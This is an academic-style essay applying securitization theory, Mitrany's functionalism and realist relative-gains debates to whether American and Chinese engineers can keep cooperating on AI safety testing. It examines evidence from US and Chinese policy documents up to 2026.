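# Securitization of AI as a Barrier to Depoliticized Technical Cooperation

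## Technical cooperation, high politics and what securitization means

Securitization is the process by which a political community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s to explain why governments take some problems out of ordinary politics and hand them to soldiers and intelligence services, while leaving others, some just as dangerous, to civilian ministries such as transport.

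The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because rival states, above all the United States and China, face some of the same dangers from it. Neither gains from an AI accident, from criminals misusing a model or from a system that its operators cannot control. Engineers seem able to settle among themselves much of the research, testing and procedure meant specifically to prevent these things, as distinct from work that makes AI more capable. It is unclear whether they can keep responsibility for this safety work once governments regard AI as a matter of national survival, and whether anyone can return it to them afterwards.

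An older theory, functionalism, gives grounds for optimism. It holds that states can cooperate on technical tasks run by specialists, separately from their political disputes. Those disputes belong to what diplomats call high politics, the matters of state survival and power that leaders and security officials decide.

### Mitrany's functionalism

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* as a pamphlet in 1943. The League of Nations had failed to prevent the war, and many writers responded by proposing a federation of Europe or of the world. Mitrany proposed starting instead with needs that states already shared. A federal constitution would have to settle who belongs, how much each vote counts and which powers members give up, and states agree least on those questions.

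In Mitrany's scheme, the task determines the organization. Railways need a continental body, since trains do not cross oceans. Shipping needs an intercontinental one, and aviation and broadcasting need a worldwide one. Nobody has to set a general rule about membership or powers in advance, because each task determines who must take part and how much authority the common body needs. Mitrany called this technical self-determination. Specialists run the body and argue about questions that have better and worse answers, such as signal frequencies or freight rates.

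A state can join a river commission without deciding whether to give up its sovereignty as a whole. It transfers some authority for one purpose, keeps its army and flag, and need not change its view of its neighbors. Mitrany expected these limited transfers to add up. As people came to depend on shared services, war would harm them more and borders would matter less in their daily lives.

The telegraph shows what he had in mind. At many European borders in the 1850s, neighboring telegraph systems were incompatible, so a clerk had to write out each incoming message and hand it to a colleague across the border to send again. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 and agreed on common equipment, codes and charges. A postal union followed at Bern in 1874. Its members let each country keep the postage it collected, on the assumption that a letter usually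 draws a reply, so they didn't have to audit one another's mail. France and Germany, which had fought a war in 1870 and 1871, both belonged to the postal union by 1876, although they had not settled their dispute over Alsace.

They also went to war again in 1914, which suggests that such unions do little to keep the peace. The war is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that matters for AI safety, which is that rivals can run a common service while they remain rivals.

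Mitrany also had practical models. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) traces part of his inspiration to James Arthur Salter, a British official who had helped to run Allied shipping in the First World War. Salter wanted experts attached to national ministries to meet in international advisory bodies and deal with one another directly, forming what the article calls a "depoliticised transnational expertocracy". But the shipping experts worked for governments that were fighting on the same side, so their success shows that specialists can coordinate well under a common political purpose, not whether they can do so when their governments are adversaries.

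Several critics consider Mitrany naive and antidemocratic for assuming that technical work generates its own answers and that the policies of international technocrats would be uncontested. *International functionalism and democracy* (Theiler, 2022) recounts this criticism and defends a more modest reading of Mitrany, in which technical self-determination is a rule for designing institutions, which work best if their form and authority follow their function. The rule does not favor technocrats over voters or imply that functional agencies would be free from political conflict. This theory is better than the naive one, but it promises less, because even an agency that suits its task perfectly may have no protection against a government that decides the task is too important to share.

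*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a rereading of Mitrany in the journal *Critique internationale*, argues that functionalism's weakness is its overly rational picture of how states behave, which implies that experts can resolve political conflicts through debate. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) find that functional need helps explain when states give power to international organizations, but is not enough on its own because governance also expresses a people's claim to rule itself. A government can turn down an arrangement that would work because it objects to who would be in charge.

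### How an issue becomes a security issue

None of these critics explains how a task that specialists have run for years becomes a matter of state. The standard explanation comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, chiefly Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan.

During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to widen the meaning of security beyond armies to include the environment, welfare and migration. They assumed that more security is always better. Wæver disputed that assumption in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He argued that the word "security" has a history and that its core meaning concerns defense and the state. In his view, calling a polluted river a security problem frames it in terms of threat and defense and gives the state the leading role, which "is not always an improvement".

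Wæver distinguished the everyday sense of being safe from security as a field of practice, in which states threaten each other, test each other's will and defend their independence. In that field, a security problem could undermine the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". For example, a state that has lost its independence no longer sets its own pension or school policy. Security problems therefore take priority over all others, and those who handle them claim the right to act outside the usual limits.

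A speech act moves an issue into this field. Wæver took the term from the philosophy of language, where it means an utterance that performs an action, such as making a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. A state representative who calls a development a matter of "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. In Wæver's main example, the communist leaderships of Eastern Europe could declare almost any social contact with the West a question of the system's survival, and then act against the people involved.

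Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, built this insight into a general method. They treated security as a particular type of politics that can arise in five sectors (military, political, economic, environmental and societal), and they distinguished securitization from politicization. The distinction rests on a scale:

- An issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it in public.
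- It is *politicized* when it becomes part of public policy, so that governments must decide, legislate and spend money on it.
- It is *securitized* when an actor presents it as a threat to survival, and others accept that the threat justifies action outside the normal bounds of political procedure.

A test that measures whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon can become a security matter without any change in its procedure. It is non-politicized while a few laboratories run it as they see fit. It becomes politicized when a bill makes it compulsory and legislators argue over the cost. It becomes a security matter if the government then declares that national survival depends on the results, classifies them and forbids its scientists to discuss the method with foreigners, and if those whose consent the government needs go along.

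The person or body that makes the claim is the *securitizing actor*. In principle anyone can try, but Buzan explains in Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan* that in practice state leaders have a privileged position, because speaking about security is part of their job. Wæver went further, saying that security is spoken "in an institutional voice, by elites".

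The *referent object* is what the actor describes as threatened and in need of protection. The test of survival is sovereignty for a state and, Wæver argued, identity for a society, because a nation fears that without its identity it could no longer live as itself. The choice of referent object shapes policy. A Chinese laboratory with an excellent model is a plausible source of danger if the referent object is the American nation, but a possible partner if it is humanity.

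An *existential threat* endangers the survival of that object, rather than its comfort or income. Military affairs do not automatically involve such a threat. Buzan's example is Denmark, which sent peacekeepers to Bosnia as ordinary foreign policy, with its own survival not at stake. Existential threats can also be non-military. Wæver reasoned that economic or political methods would raise security problems too if they could overturn a state's political order as thoroughly as an invasion.

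*Exceptional measures* are the steps the threat is supposed to justify, such as secrecy, conscription, limits on rights that people otherwise take for granted, and spending that skips the usual scrutiny. Buzan describes this as an attempt to take things out of normal politics and give them emergency priority. He credits Wæver with the term "panic politics" for it.

### The audience, and what makes it agree

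The *audience* is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. Until the audience accepts it, a claim that something threatens survival is only a *securitizing move*. Buzan gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the American public at first tolerated the official definition of the threat but later stopped believing that it justified the war. The invasion of Iraq was contested from early on.

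The theory's founders did not always give the audience this much weight. In 1995 Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), a political community treats something as an existential threat to a valued object, which enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures. The two definitions require very different evidence from a case study. A minister's speech is almost enough to establish securitization under the first, but under the second it is only evidence of a securitizing move, and the researcher must still identify who accepted the move and which rules they agreed to suspend.

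The audience need not be the general public. Wæver explained the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 as a speech act that failed inside the ruling elite. Those regimes had invoked security for decades without popular legitimacy, but in 1989 they lost the belief of their own inner circle, until nobody wanted to issue the call to order. In a democracy, the decisive audience for an AI policy might similarly be a legislative committee or the officials who write licensing rules.

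Invoking security is also risky. Wæver compared it to raising the bet, because the actor turns a particular dispute into a test of the whole order and may lose that test in public. He noted that small states often decline to call something a security problem if they could do nothing about it anyway, as Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

The Copenhagen School lists three *facilitating conditions* that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed, though none guarantees success. The first is that the claim follows the form listeners expect of a security argument, with a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out if they act now. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience, which gives a defense minister an advantage over a blogger. The third is the nature of the alleged threat. Tanks are easier to make people fear than fishing boats, especially if they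 belong to a country with a record of hostility.

Stritzel argues that the attempt to build a comprehensive theory from these ideas suffers from internal tensions and is often too vague. The criticism has some merit, because the theory doesn't specify how large an audience must agree or how far a measure must depart from normal rules to count as exceptional. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the same export regulation is securitization or strict trade policy. The concepts are more useful for deciding what to ask about a case than for measuring how securitized it is.

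### Real dangers and accepted threats

Securitization theorists do not judge whether a threat is real. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later formula that "securityness" is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". Buzan describes his approach as analytical, in that he studies how others come to accept something as a threat and takes no side on whether they should. A society can err by seeing threats where there are none (paranoia) or by overlooking real ones (complacency).

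Buzan's favorite example of complacency is asteroids. Scientists know roughly how often asteroids of various sizes hit the Earth. By his account, a person is more likely to die from an impact than in an aircraft, and the technology to address the threat exists. Industry would welcome the contracts, Hollywood has made films about the subject, and world leaders might like a common project. Yet nobody had securitized asteroids when he gave the interview, and he admitted that he did not know why.

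A government can securitize AI whether the danger is real or exaggerated. A person can believe that advanced AI might kill a great many people and also think that security agencies are the wrong bodies to manage the problem. Even people who think the danger is exaggerated can recognize that AI has come to be treated as a security issue.

There is a respectable case for deliberately calling environmental problems security issues. Wæver reports Buzan's argument that national security has enormous power to mobilize a society, and that a large enough environmental threat might need that power. Wæver agreed that the label dramatizes a problem effectively but still advised against it. He argued that security is a contest between opposing wills, and nobody degrades the environment to defeat an enemy. The label also favors centralized state organizations, which are poorly suited to most global environmental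 problems. It encourages thinking in terms of us and them, which draws attention away from a country's own contribution to the damage. Wæver preferred to treat such problems as part of economics, where producers and consumers could be made to count the costs.

How far this applies to AI depends on the danger in question. A model that fails in a way its developers did not foresee resembles pollution, since no one intends the harm. A foreign military that uses a model to hack into power stations is a traditional security problem. AI poses both kinds of danger, sometimes in the same system, which makes them harder to separate than they were for rivers. Wæver also ended his essay by allowing that securitization may at times seem necessary, for instance to limit power rivalry in Europe.

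### Desecuritization, macrosecuritization and riskification

*Desecuritization* is the return of an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics or administration. Wæver borrowed the peace researcher Egbert Jahn's idea of turning threats into challenges, so that people could handle by ordinary means what they had treated as a question of survival. This can happen in several ways, such as through negotiation or the sudden failure of the security claim. Buzan cites the end of the Cold War, when a threat that most people on both sides had accepted disappeared within four or five years.

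*Macrosecuritization* is securitization whose referent object, the thing said to be threatened, is larger than a state, such as humanity or a civilization. Buzan's examples are the Cold War and the attempt to make the war on terrorism its successor. Each covered a very large strategic domain and set priorities for lesser security issues over a long period. Such claims need acceptance in many countries at once, and many fail.

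The political scientist Olaf Corry proposed the term *riskification* in 2012, in work on climate change, to describe treating an issue as a risk to be managed over time rather than an enemy or emergency to be defeated. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible and calls for precaution, monitoring and changes in one's own conduct, whereas a threat in the Copenhagen sense directly causes harm and calls for defense.

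### Security without a speech

The Copenhagen account requires a moment when somebody speaks and somebody else accepts, but much security policy has no such moment. McDonald makes a version of this objection in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*. He finds the framework too narrow because it focuses on the speech of dominant actors, the moment of intervention and the naming of threats.

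The Paris School, associated with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and private contractors. Croft lists this approach, as "insecuritization theory", among the main European alternatives to American security studies. Bigo studied the professionals who manage European borders. They share databases, draw up risk profiles and decide whose papers to check more closely, and a tool they built to catch smugglers can later be used to screen asylum seekers. Many small decisions like these make migration a security matter, even if no leader has ever called it a threat to survival.

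In Bigo's account, the professionals also have interests. They compete for budgets and authority, and each agency tends to define danger as whatever it is equipped to find. For the Paris School, specialists who concentrate on the job can therefore pull a task toward power politics, whereas Mitrany thought they would pull it away.

For AI, this approach widens the range of relevant evidence. A president may praise scientific exchange while a consular officer delays the visa, a university lawyer advises against the joint paper and a company's compliance department blocks the foreign account. Each follows a procedure, and none needs to believe that the visiting researcher endangers the nation. But if every background check counts as securitization, the term becomes too broad to be useful, which is the fault Wæver found in the campaign to widen security. A routine is stronger evidence of securitization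 when it is new, when it treats foreigners from a rival state differently, or when it stops work that used to go ahead.

### Who draws the line

Functionalism and securitization theory disagree about where the boundary between the technical and the political comes from. Mitrany took it more or less as given. He held that some tasks are technical by nature, that their requirements are evident from the tasks themselves, and that cooperation should begin with them and leave political disputes aside. For Wæver and Buzan, no issue is inherently technical or political. Political actors draw the boundary and can later redraw it, and others accept or resist it. To find out whether American and Chinese engineers could share a method for testing AI models, a functionalist would examine the method, while a securitization theorist would ask who has the authority to call it a security matter and who would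 have to agree.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Mitrany, as Theiler reads him, allows for political conflict inside technical agencies, and the Copenhagen School admits, in its third facilitating condition, that features of the thing itself make it easier or harder to convince an audience that it is dangerous. A postal tariff is harder for a securitizing actor to present as a danger than a method that also reveals how to make a model more powerful.

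But the theories make different predictions for when a rivalry turns bitter, and the history of the telegraph gives some support to each. On August 5, 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's undersea cables in the English Channel. The two governments had followed common rules for sending telegrams for decades, but those rules protected the cables only while both governments wanted them to. The International Telegraph Union's office in neutral Switzerland survived the war, and in the 1920s its members, including Britain and Germany, resumed setting technical rules together.

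## How a security label could stop technical cooperation

In wartime a government can end a technical arrangement in an hour by cutting a cable. In peacetime a security label has to work through offices and procedures. The argument that it blocks cooperation on AI safety is a chain of five claims:

1. Political leaders, and the people whose consent they need, accept that AI is decisive for national survival.
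2. Security agencies gain authority over AI.
3. Those agencies extend secrecy, licensing and vetting from the most dangerous work to the work next to it, including safety research.
4. Officials count a rival's gain as a loss for their own country.
5. Specialists need permission to choose partners, share methods or publish results, so they lose the discretion that functionalism relies on.

The full argument needs all five claims, and each can fail separately. Officials could believe that AI matters for survival and still leave it to a science ministry. A security agency could take charge and then run joint tests with the rival itself, which would end Mitrany's kind of cooperation without ending cooperation. Different evidence bears on each claim:

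| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and their audience accept AI as decisive for survival | A legislature or cabinet suspends a normal rule and gives survival as the reason | Leaders make the claim, and the body that must agree rejects or ignores it |
| Security agencies gain authority | A defense or intelligence agency acquires the power to veto research exchanges | A civilian agency consults them but keeps the final decision |
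| Secrecy, licensing and vetting spread | Safety projects that used to go ahead freely now need a license, although their content is the same | Agencies restrict weapons-related work and leave neighboring safety work alone |
| Officials count a rival's gain as a loss | They refuse an exchange that they agree would make their own country safer, because the rival would benefit too | They approve exchanges from which they expect the rival to gain more |
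| Specialists lose discretion | Scientists need permission for choices they used to make, or stop proposing projects | Scientists still choose partners and methods within published rules |

### Signs of the chain in American policy

It is easy to find claims that AI is a matter of survival, but harder to show that people accept them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects such claims from American officials and companies, including OpenAI's warning to the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. But the moratorium never became law, and the House vote is poor evidence that members believed this argument, because the moratorium was part of a much larger bill.

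These speakers invoked national security to keep regulators away from AI companies rather than to put security agencies in charge of them. The barrier argument does not predict this goal. Talk of survival can therefore be common even when security agencies gain no authority.

There is some evidence that secrecy has reached safety testing. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many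 details of the process were still confidential later that week. The White House had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

This is weak evidence that secrecy spreads to neighboring work, because measuring a model's hacking ability is close to measuring a weapon. Testers also have an ordinary reason to hide their questions, since a model that has trained on them gets a misleadingly high score. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a standard test of the risks models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the government's AI testing center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry is about as close to weapons as hacking is, so a test's subject alone does not determine whether the government keeps it secret.

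Vetting could spread less noticeably. Before academics work with partners in a rival country, they typically have to assess whether others could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). They may also have to check names against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, an American register of items subject to export controls, such as encryption software. Few of these tools are tailored to a particular technology. An official who applies them to AI may not be able to easily tell a test for dangerous behavior from a method for making a model stronger, and could stop safety research without meaning to.

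Restrictions do not spread automatically. In a 2020 study of relations between the European Union and Russia, the political scientist Tom Casier found that trade, energy and educational exchanges could continue while security relations deteriorated into confrontation. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies this study to AI. People who negotiate contracts or solve technical problems together deal with particular counterparts, whereas leaders far from that work see the other side in the abstract. On this account, conflict reaches technical fields mainly when leaders decide to impose it, for example through sanctions. Max puts export controls and visa policies for AI talent in the same category.

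The European case has become less reassuring since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the EU set out to end its imports of Russian gas. The gas trade stayed separate from politics only as long as governments tolerated it. AI safety research also has no equivalent of the gas companies and customers who lose money and complain when trade stops.

### A joint test for biological weapons risk

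Suppose American and Chinese engineers want to know whether a leading model from each country would help an amateur build a biological weapon. They write questions about obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen. Some volunteers answer with a model's help and others without it, and biologists grade the answers. In a step called elicitation, the engineers also try prompts and tools that draw out each model's best performance, because a test that underrates a model is useless as a warning.

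While officials in both capitals regard the project as product safety, each laboratory has a partner with the same problem. Once officials accept that AI is decisive for survival, they treat the models as strategic assets and the test scores as intelligence about them. A security agency then decides whether the project goes ahead, instead of a science or health ministry. That agency would classify the questions and the answer key, which show the steps experts consider difficult. It might also require a license for the testing software and vet the biologists for military links.

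Officials then ask what the rival would gain, and it could gain something. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved results on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now have this instruction built into their standing prompts. An elicitation method can therefore also improve the model. A reliable score for a dangerous skill would also help anyone trying to build a model with that skill measure their progress. Joint testing may require privileged access to the models and the test systems, which a hostile partner could compromise.

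By this point, someone else decides which questions the engineers may show, which prompts they may explain and whom they may invite.

The example does not clearly show that the label is to blame, because biodefense officials would want to protect much of this material anyway. The label's effect should be easier to see in project decisions that reveal little, such as how many biologists should grade each answer or how to report uncertainty in a score. An agency guarding only dangerous information would withhold the answer key but let the engineers settle these questions. If it blocks that work too, it is treating the whole subject as a security matter.

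### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how an exchange can win approval one year and lose it the next without changing in any way. An official approves an exchange if

S − λL > 0

where S is the safety benefit, L is the rival's capability gain and λ (lambda) is the weight that the official places on that gain. The rule is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities.

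If the joint test has S = 10 and L = 4, the official approves it at λ = 1, because 10 − 4 = 6, but refuses it at λ = 3, because 10 − 12 = −2. The decision changes at λ = S/L = 2.5.

If the engineers leave out the elicitation methods, S falls to 7 and L to 1. At λ = 3 the smaller test scores 7 − 3 = 4, and keeps its approval until λ reaches 7. So as λ rises, officials who follow the rule should first stop the projects that give the rival the most capability for each unit of safety. If they stop projects regardless of that ratio, they are no longer weighing safety against the rival's gains. That would be closer to Wæver's idea of a security problem, which takes priority over every other question.

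### The realist alternative

Realists, who emphasize that states compete with no authority above them, explain λ more simply, as the result of rivalry and the technology itself. AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes, so a government that fears a rival will restrict exchanges whatever vocabulary it uses. In the realist view, officials use the security label because λ is already high.

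The idea behind λ comes from this school. Joseph Grieco set out the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). States aim above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", in a passage quoted by Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*. A state may therefore turn down an arrangement that would bring it large absolute gains, if it expects its partner to gain more. Grieco expressed this as

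U = V − k(W − V)

where U is the value of the arrangement to the state, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. The λ in the decision rule is cruder, because it penalizes everything the rival gains and not just the gap.

Lieshout found that Grieco's formula does not behave as intended. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 units from an arrangement and its partner expects to gain 60. A state that refuses whenever its partner gains more would decline. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

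Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if the state refuses to cooperate, and this objection matters more for AI safety. A state will cooperate with an ally that gains far more than it does if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. If refusing the joint test makes it more likely that terrorists use a model to start an epidemic in both countries, the state has to include that risk in its decision.

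Even scholars who work with relative gains disagree about what makes them important. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of fixed preferences. The main constraint in the model is the cost of fighting. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a government could turn a temporary lead into a lasting military advantage. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a small gain for the rival should worry officials less, although public scores are weak evidence about military systems.

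Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but matter much less when there are more. The United States and China lead in AI, so their rivalry is close to the two-actor case, where the realist argument is strongest.

In an exchange by Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. Their disagreement poses a difficulty for a realist account of AI policy, because unless realists can say in advance how high λ should be for a given rivalry, they can attribute any refusal to cooperate to rivalry afterwards.

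### Who judges, and who has to prove what

A securitization theorist can grant that rivalry raises λ and still deny that rivalry alone determines the decision, because somebody has to make the judgment. Superiors will blame a health official if an epidemic follows a missed warning, and a security officer if a secret leaks. The two may know the same things about China and still weight L differently. How a government frames AI helps determine which of them decides whether to approve cooperation.

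Framing also shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the engineers know only that L lies between 1 and 7, with 4 as the best guess, and that λ is 1.5. If objectors must show that the exchange is dangerous, the official uses the best guess and gets 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. If the engineers must show that it is harmless, the official uses the worst case and gets 10 − 1.5 × 7 = −0.5. The exchange goes ahead only in the first case, although the rivalry, the technology and λ are the same in both.

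This reply depends on knowing when a government has adopted the security frame, and the theory is weak on this point. According to McDonald, Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the theory leaves the audience's role unclear because it relies on a philosophy of language in which the utterance itself performs the act. For AI, the possible audiences include the legislators and officials who make the rules and the laboratories that must obey them, and these audiences may disagree.

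McDonald adds that the theory barely explains what it means for an audience to back a claim, or how an observer could tell that it had. In McDonald's example, Tony Blair's case against Iraq's alleged weapons programs, the securitization could date from Blair's public warnings, the parliamentary vote on sending troops or even the invasion. A researcher who can choose among such dates can make the label precede the restrictions in almost any case.

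The theory's narrow focus on speech, which McDonald also criticizes, can lead to the opposite error. Unannounced vetting can itself persuade people that a subject is dangerous. A researcher who looks only for speeches would then find no security label to explain a rise in refusals, and would wrongly attribute it to rivalry. It is safer to date the change by an administrative act, such as a transfer of the power to approve exchanges, and to choose that act before counting refusals.

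### Events that would separate the explanations

The most informative case would be a domestic reorganization, unrelated to China, that moves approval of AI exchanges from a science agency to a security agency. Relations with China and the abilities of the leading models would need to stay much the same. If refusals then rise, even for projects that reveal little sensitive information, and fall again when the science agency regains its authority, the label has an effect of its own. If refusals had already risen after a military crisis or a jump in AI capability, and the reorganization made no difference, the realist explanation is correct.

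The treatment of allies is another test of whether fear of relative gains explains the new rules. Realists expect restrictions to fall mainly on China, since a Chinese gain threatens the United States more than a British one. If the rules also stop harmless work with British engineers, that fear explains them poorly, unless officials have good reason to think the work would reach China through Britain.

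The sequence is rarely this clear. A crisis can lead to the speech, the reorganization and the refusals within a few months, and their order then reveals little. Events after the crisis may be more useful. If relations improve but the security agency keeps rejecting exchanges that it approved of before the crisis, rivalry cannot fully explain the refusals.

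## Whether Washington and Beijing treat AI as a security matter

The argument that a security label blocks cooperation starts from the claim that leaders, and the people whose consent they need, accept AI as decisive for national survival. Official language is the natural place to check this, and several researchers have counted and compared the words the US and Chinese governments use. Word counts can identify securitizing moves, but finding out whether an audience accepted them also requires looking at laws, budgets and procedures.

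### Threat and risk in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts as speech acts. The texts came from government bodies, scientific organizations, individual experts, and the press (mainly CNN and *The New York Times*). The researchers labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

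Threat language usually names an opponent and is used to justify secrecy or other exceptional action. Risk language is used to justify precautions and is close to what Corry called riskification. In ordinary politics, by contrast, officials weigh a goal against other goals and accept trade-offs.

The clearest contrast in the coding is between two official documents. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, published an interim report in 2019. Militarization accounts for 10.67% of the coded passages in that report, about three times the share for regulation (3.34%). In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounts for 20.32%, almost thirteen times the share for militarization (1.60%).

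The pattern is similar across all 25 texts combined. Regulation appears with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times, although risk codes are only three times as common as threat codes overall. The code for adversaries appears with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. Americans who describe AI as a risk tend to also discuss rules, while discussion of armed forces tends to come from those who describe an opponent.

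These percentages are a poor measure of securitization, though. The highest militarization score that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 paper by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators and doesn't recommend policies. The paper discusses the military because its subject is AI and national security. Its score is four times that of the commission's report, but that doesn't show that its author was more eager to suspend normal politics.

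The main comparison has the same problem. It sets an executive order instructing civilian agencies, which has to discuss rules, against a document from a national security commission, which has to discuss defense. The two documents also come from different years and presidencies. The researchers considered whether Trump's first administration preferred threat language and Biden's preferred risk language, but found the evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on AI in federal agencies reads more like risk management. Their collection of documents is small and mixed and ends in 2024, and they don't report checking whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes.

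The evidence does support a more modest conclusion, that by 2024 the American government had no single way of talking about AI. Defense bodies spoke of adversaries and the White House spoke of risks. A speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken in September 2024 contained no security language of either kind. (Most of the scientists' statements in the collection differed from all of these, since they warned of a danger to humanity.)

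Governments can also invoke unusual powers in mild language, which an analysis of their wording alone would miss. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as normal politics, comparable to what drug and aircraft makers have to do. But Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War.

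### Washington since 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites this line as evidence that the new administration was avoiding the word "safety". It describes more continuity in policy, since Trump and Biden both restricted China's access to advanced chips, wanted American influence over technical standards and were willing to talk to Beijing on a few selected issues.

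The strategy documents that followed describe AI as a race. The administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo for the military that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (models that don't reliably do what their designers intend).

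These plans still included safety work. The July 2025 plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research program on how models reach their outputs, how people can keep control of them and how well they withstand attack. This is better evidence for the barrier argument than any slogan about a race, because it would put a defense agency in charge of safety research. But the plan only recommended that DARPA lead the program, and DARPA has funded plenty of open university research.

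In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that American officials went from treating AI as a general-purpose technology to treating it as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this the "securitization" of AI and considers it a structural change rather than a short-term tactic. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) also warns of "excessive securitisation". Xiao doesn't apply the term to China in either article, so the articles are more useful as evidence of how Washington's language comes across in Beijing than as a comparison of the two countries. According to Xiao, both sides now ask whether any joint initiative would help the other.

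In 2026, Washington still talks about AI mainly in terms of China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that officials and lawmakers feared China would use powerful AI for surveillance, hacking and military decisions. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months.

In most of these statements, the danger is that China will have better AI, and the remedy is to build American AI faster. Treating AI itself as the threat would instead be a reason to slow down or impose controls at home. An official who accepts the first view can support safety research and still have a strong reason to oppose doing it with Chinese partners.

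### Mobilization and trade-offs in Beijing

Zeng's early account of the Chinese side, *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Two domestic conditions contributed to this: an old anxiety about technological weakness, which Chinese leaders link to the country's 19th-century defeats by better-armed foreign powers, and the Communist Party's need to protect its own rule. Tension with the United States added to both.

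In the standard theory, an actor invokes security to escape the normal rules. Chinese leaders face fewer rules of that kind, but they have to get thousands of local officials and companies to act on a priority, and a security argument helps with that. Zeng also saw a risk that the same argument could turn Beijing's policy inward and damage the industry it was supposed to strengthen.

Military writing from the period shows some sources of the anxiety. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by officers, defense engineers and academics. They wrote little on the subject until 2015. Interest rose quickly after the Pentagon announced a strategy for using new technology to keep its lead and AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. The White House published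 two reports on AI in 2016, and China's national AI plan, which followed in July 2017, had considerable similarities to them.

Hu Xiaofeng of the military's National Defence University, one of the most prominent writers, warned that "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". His warning has the form that the Copenhagen School expects of a security argument, with a mortal danger and a point of no return. However, the study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so it was almost bound to find mainly military concerns. The articles are also public and unofficial. They show that Chinese strategists took American plans as a warning and a model, but not that the leadership thought of AI mainly as a security matter.

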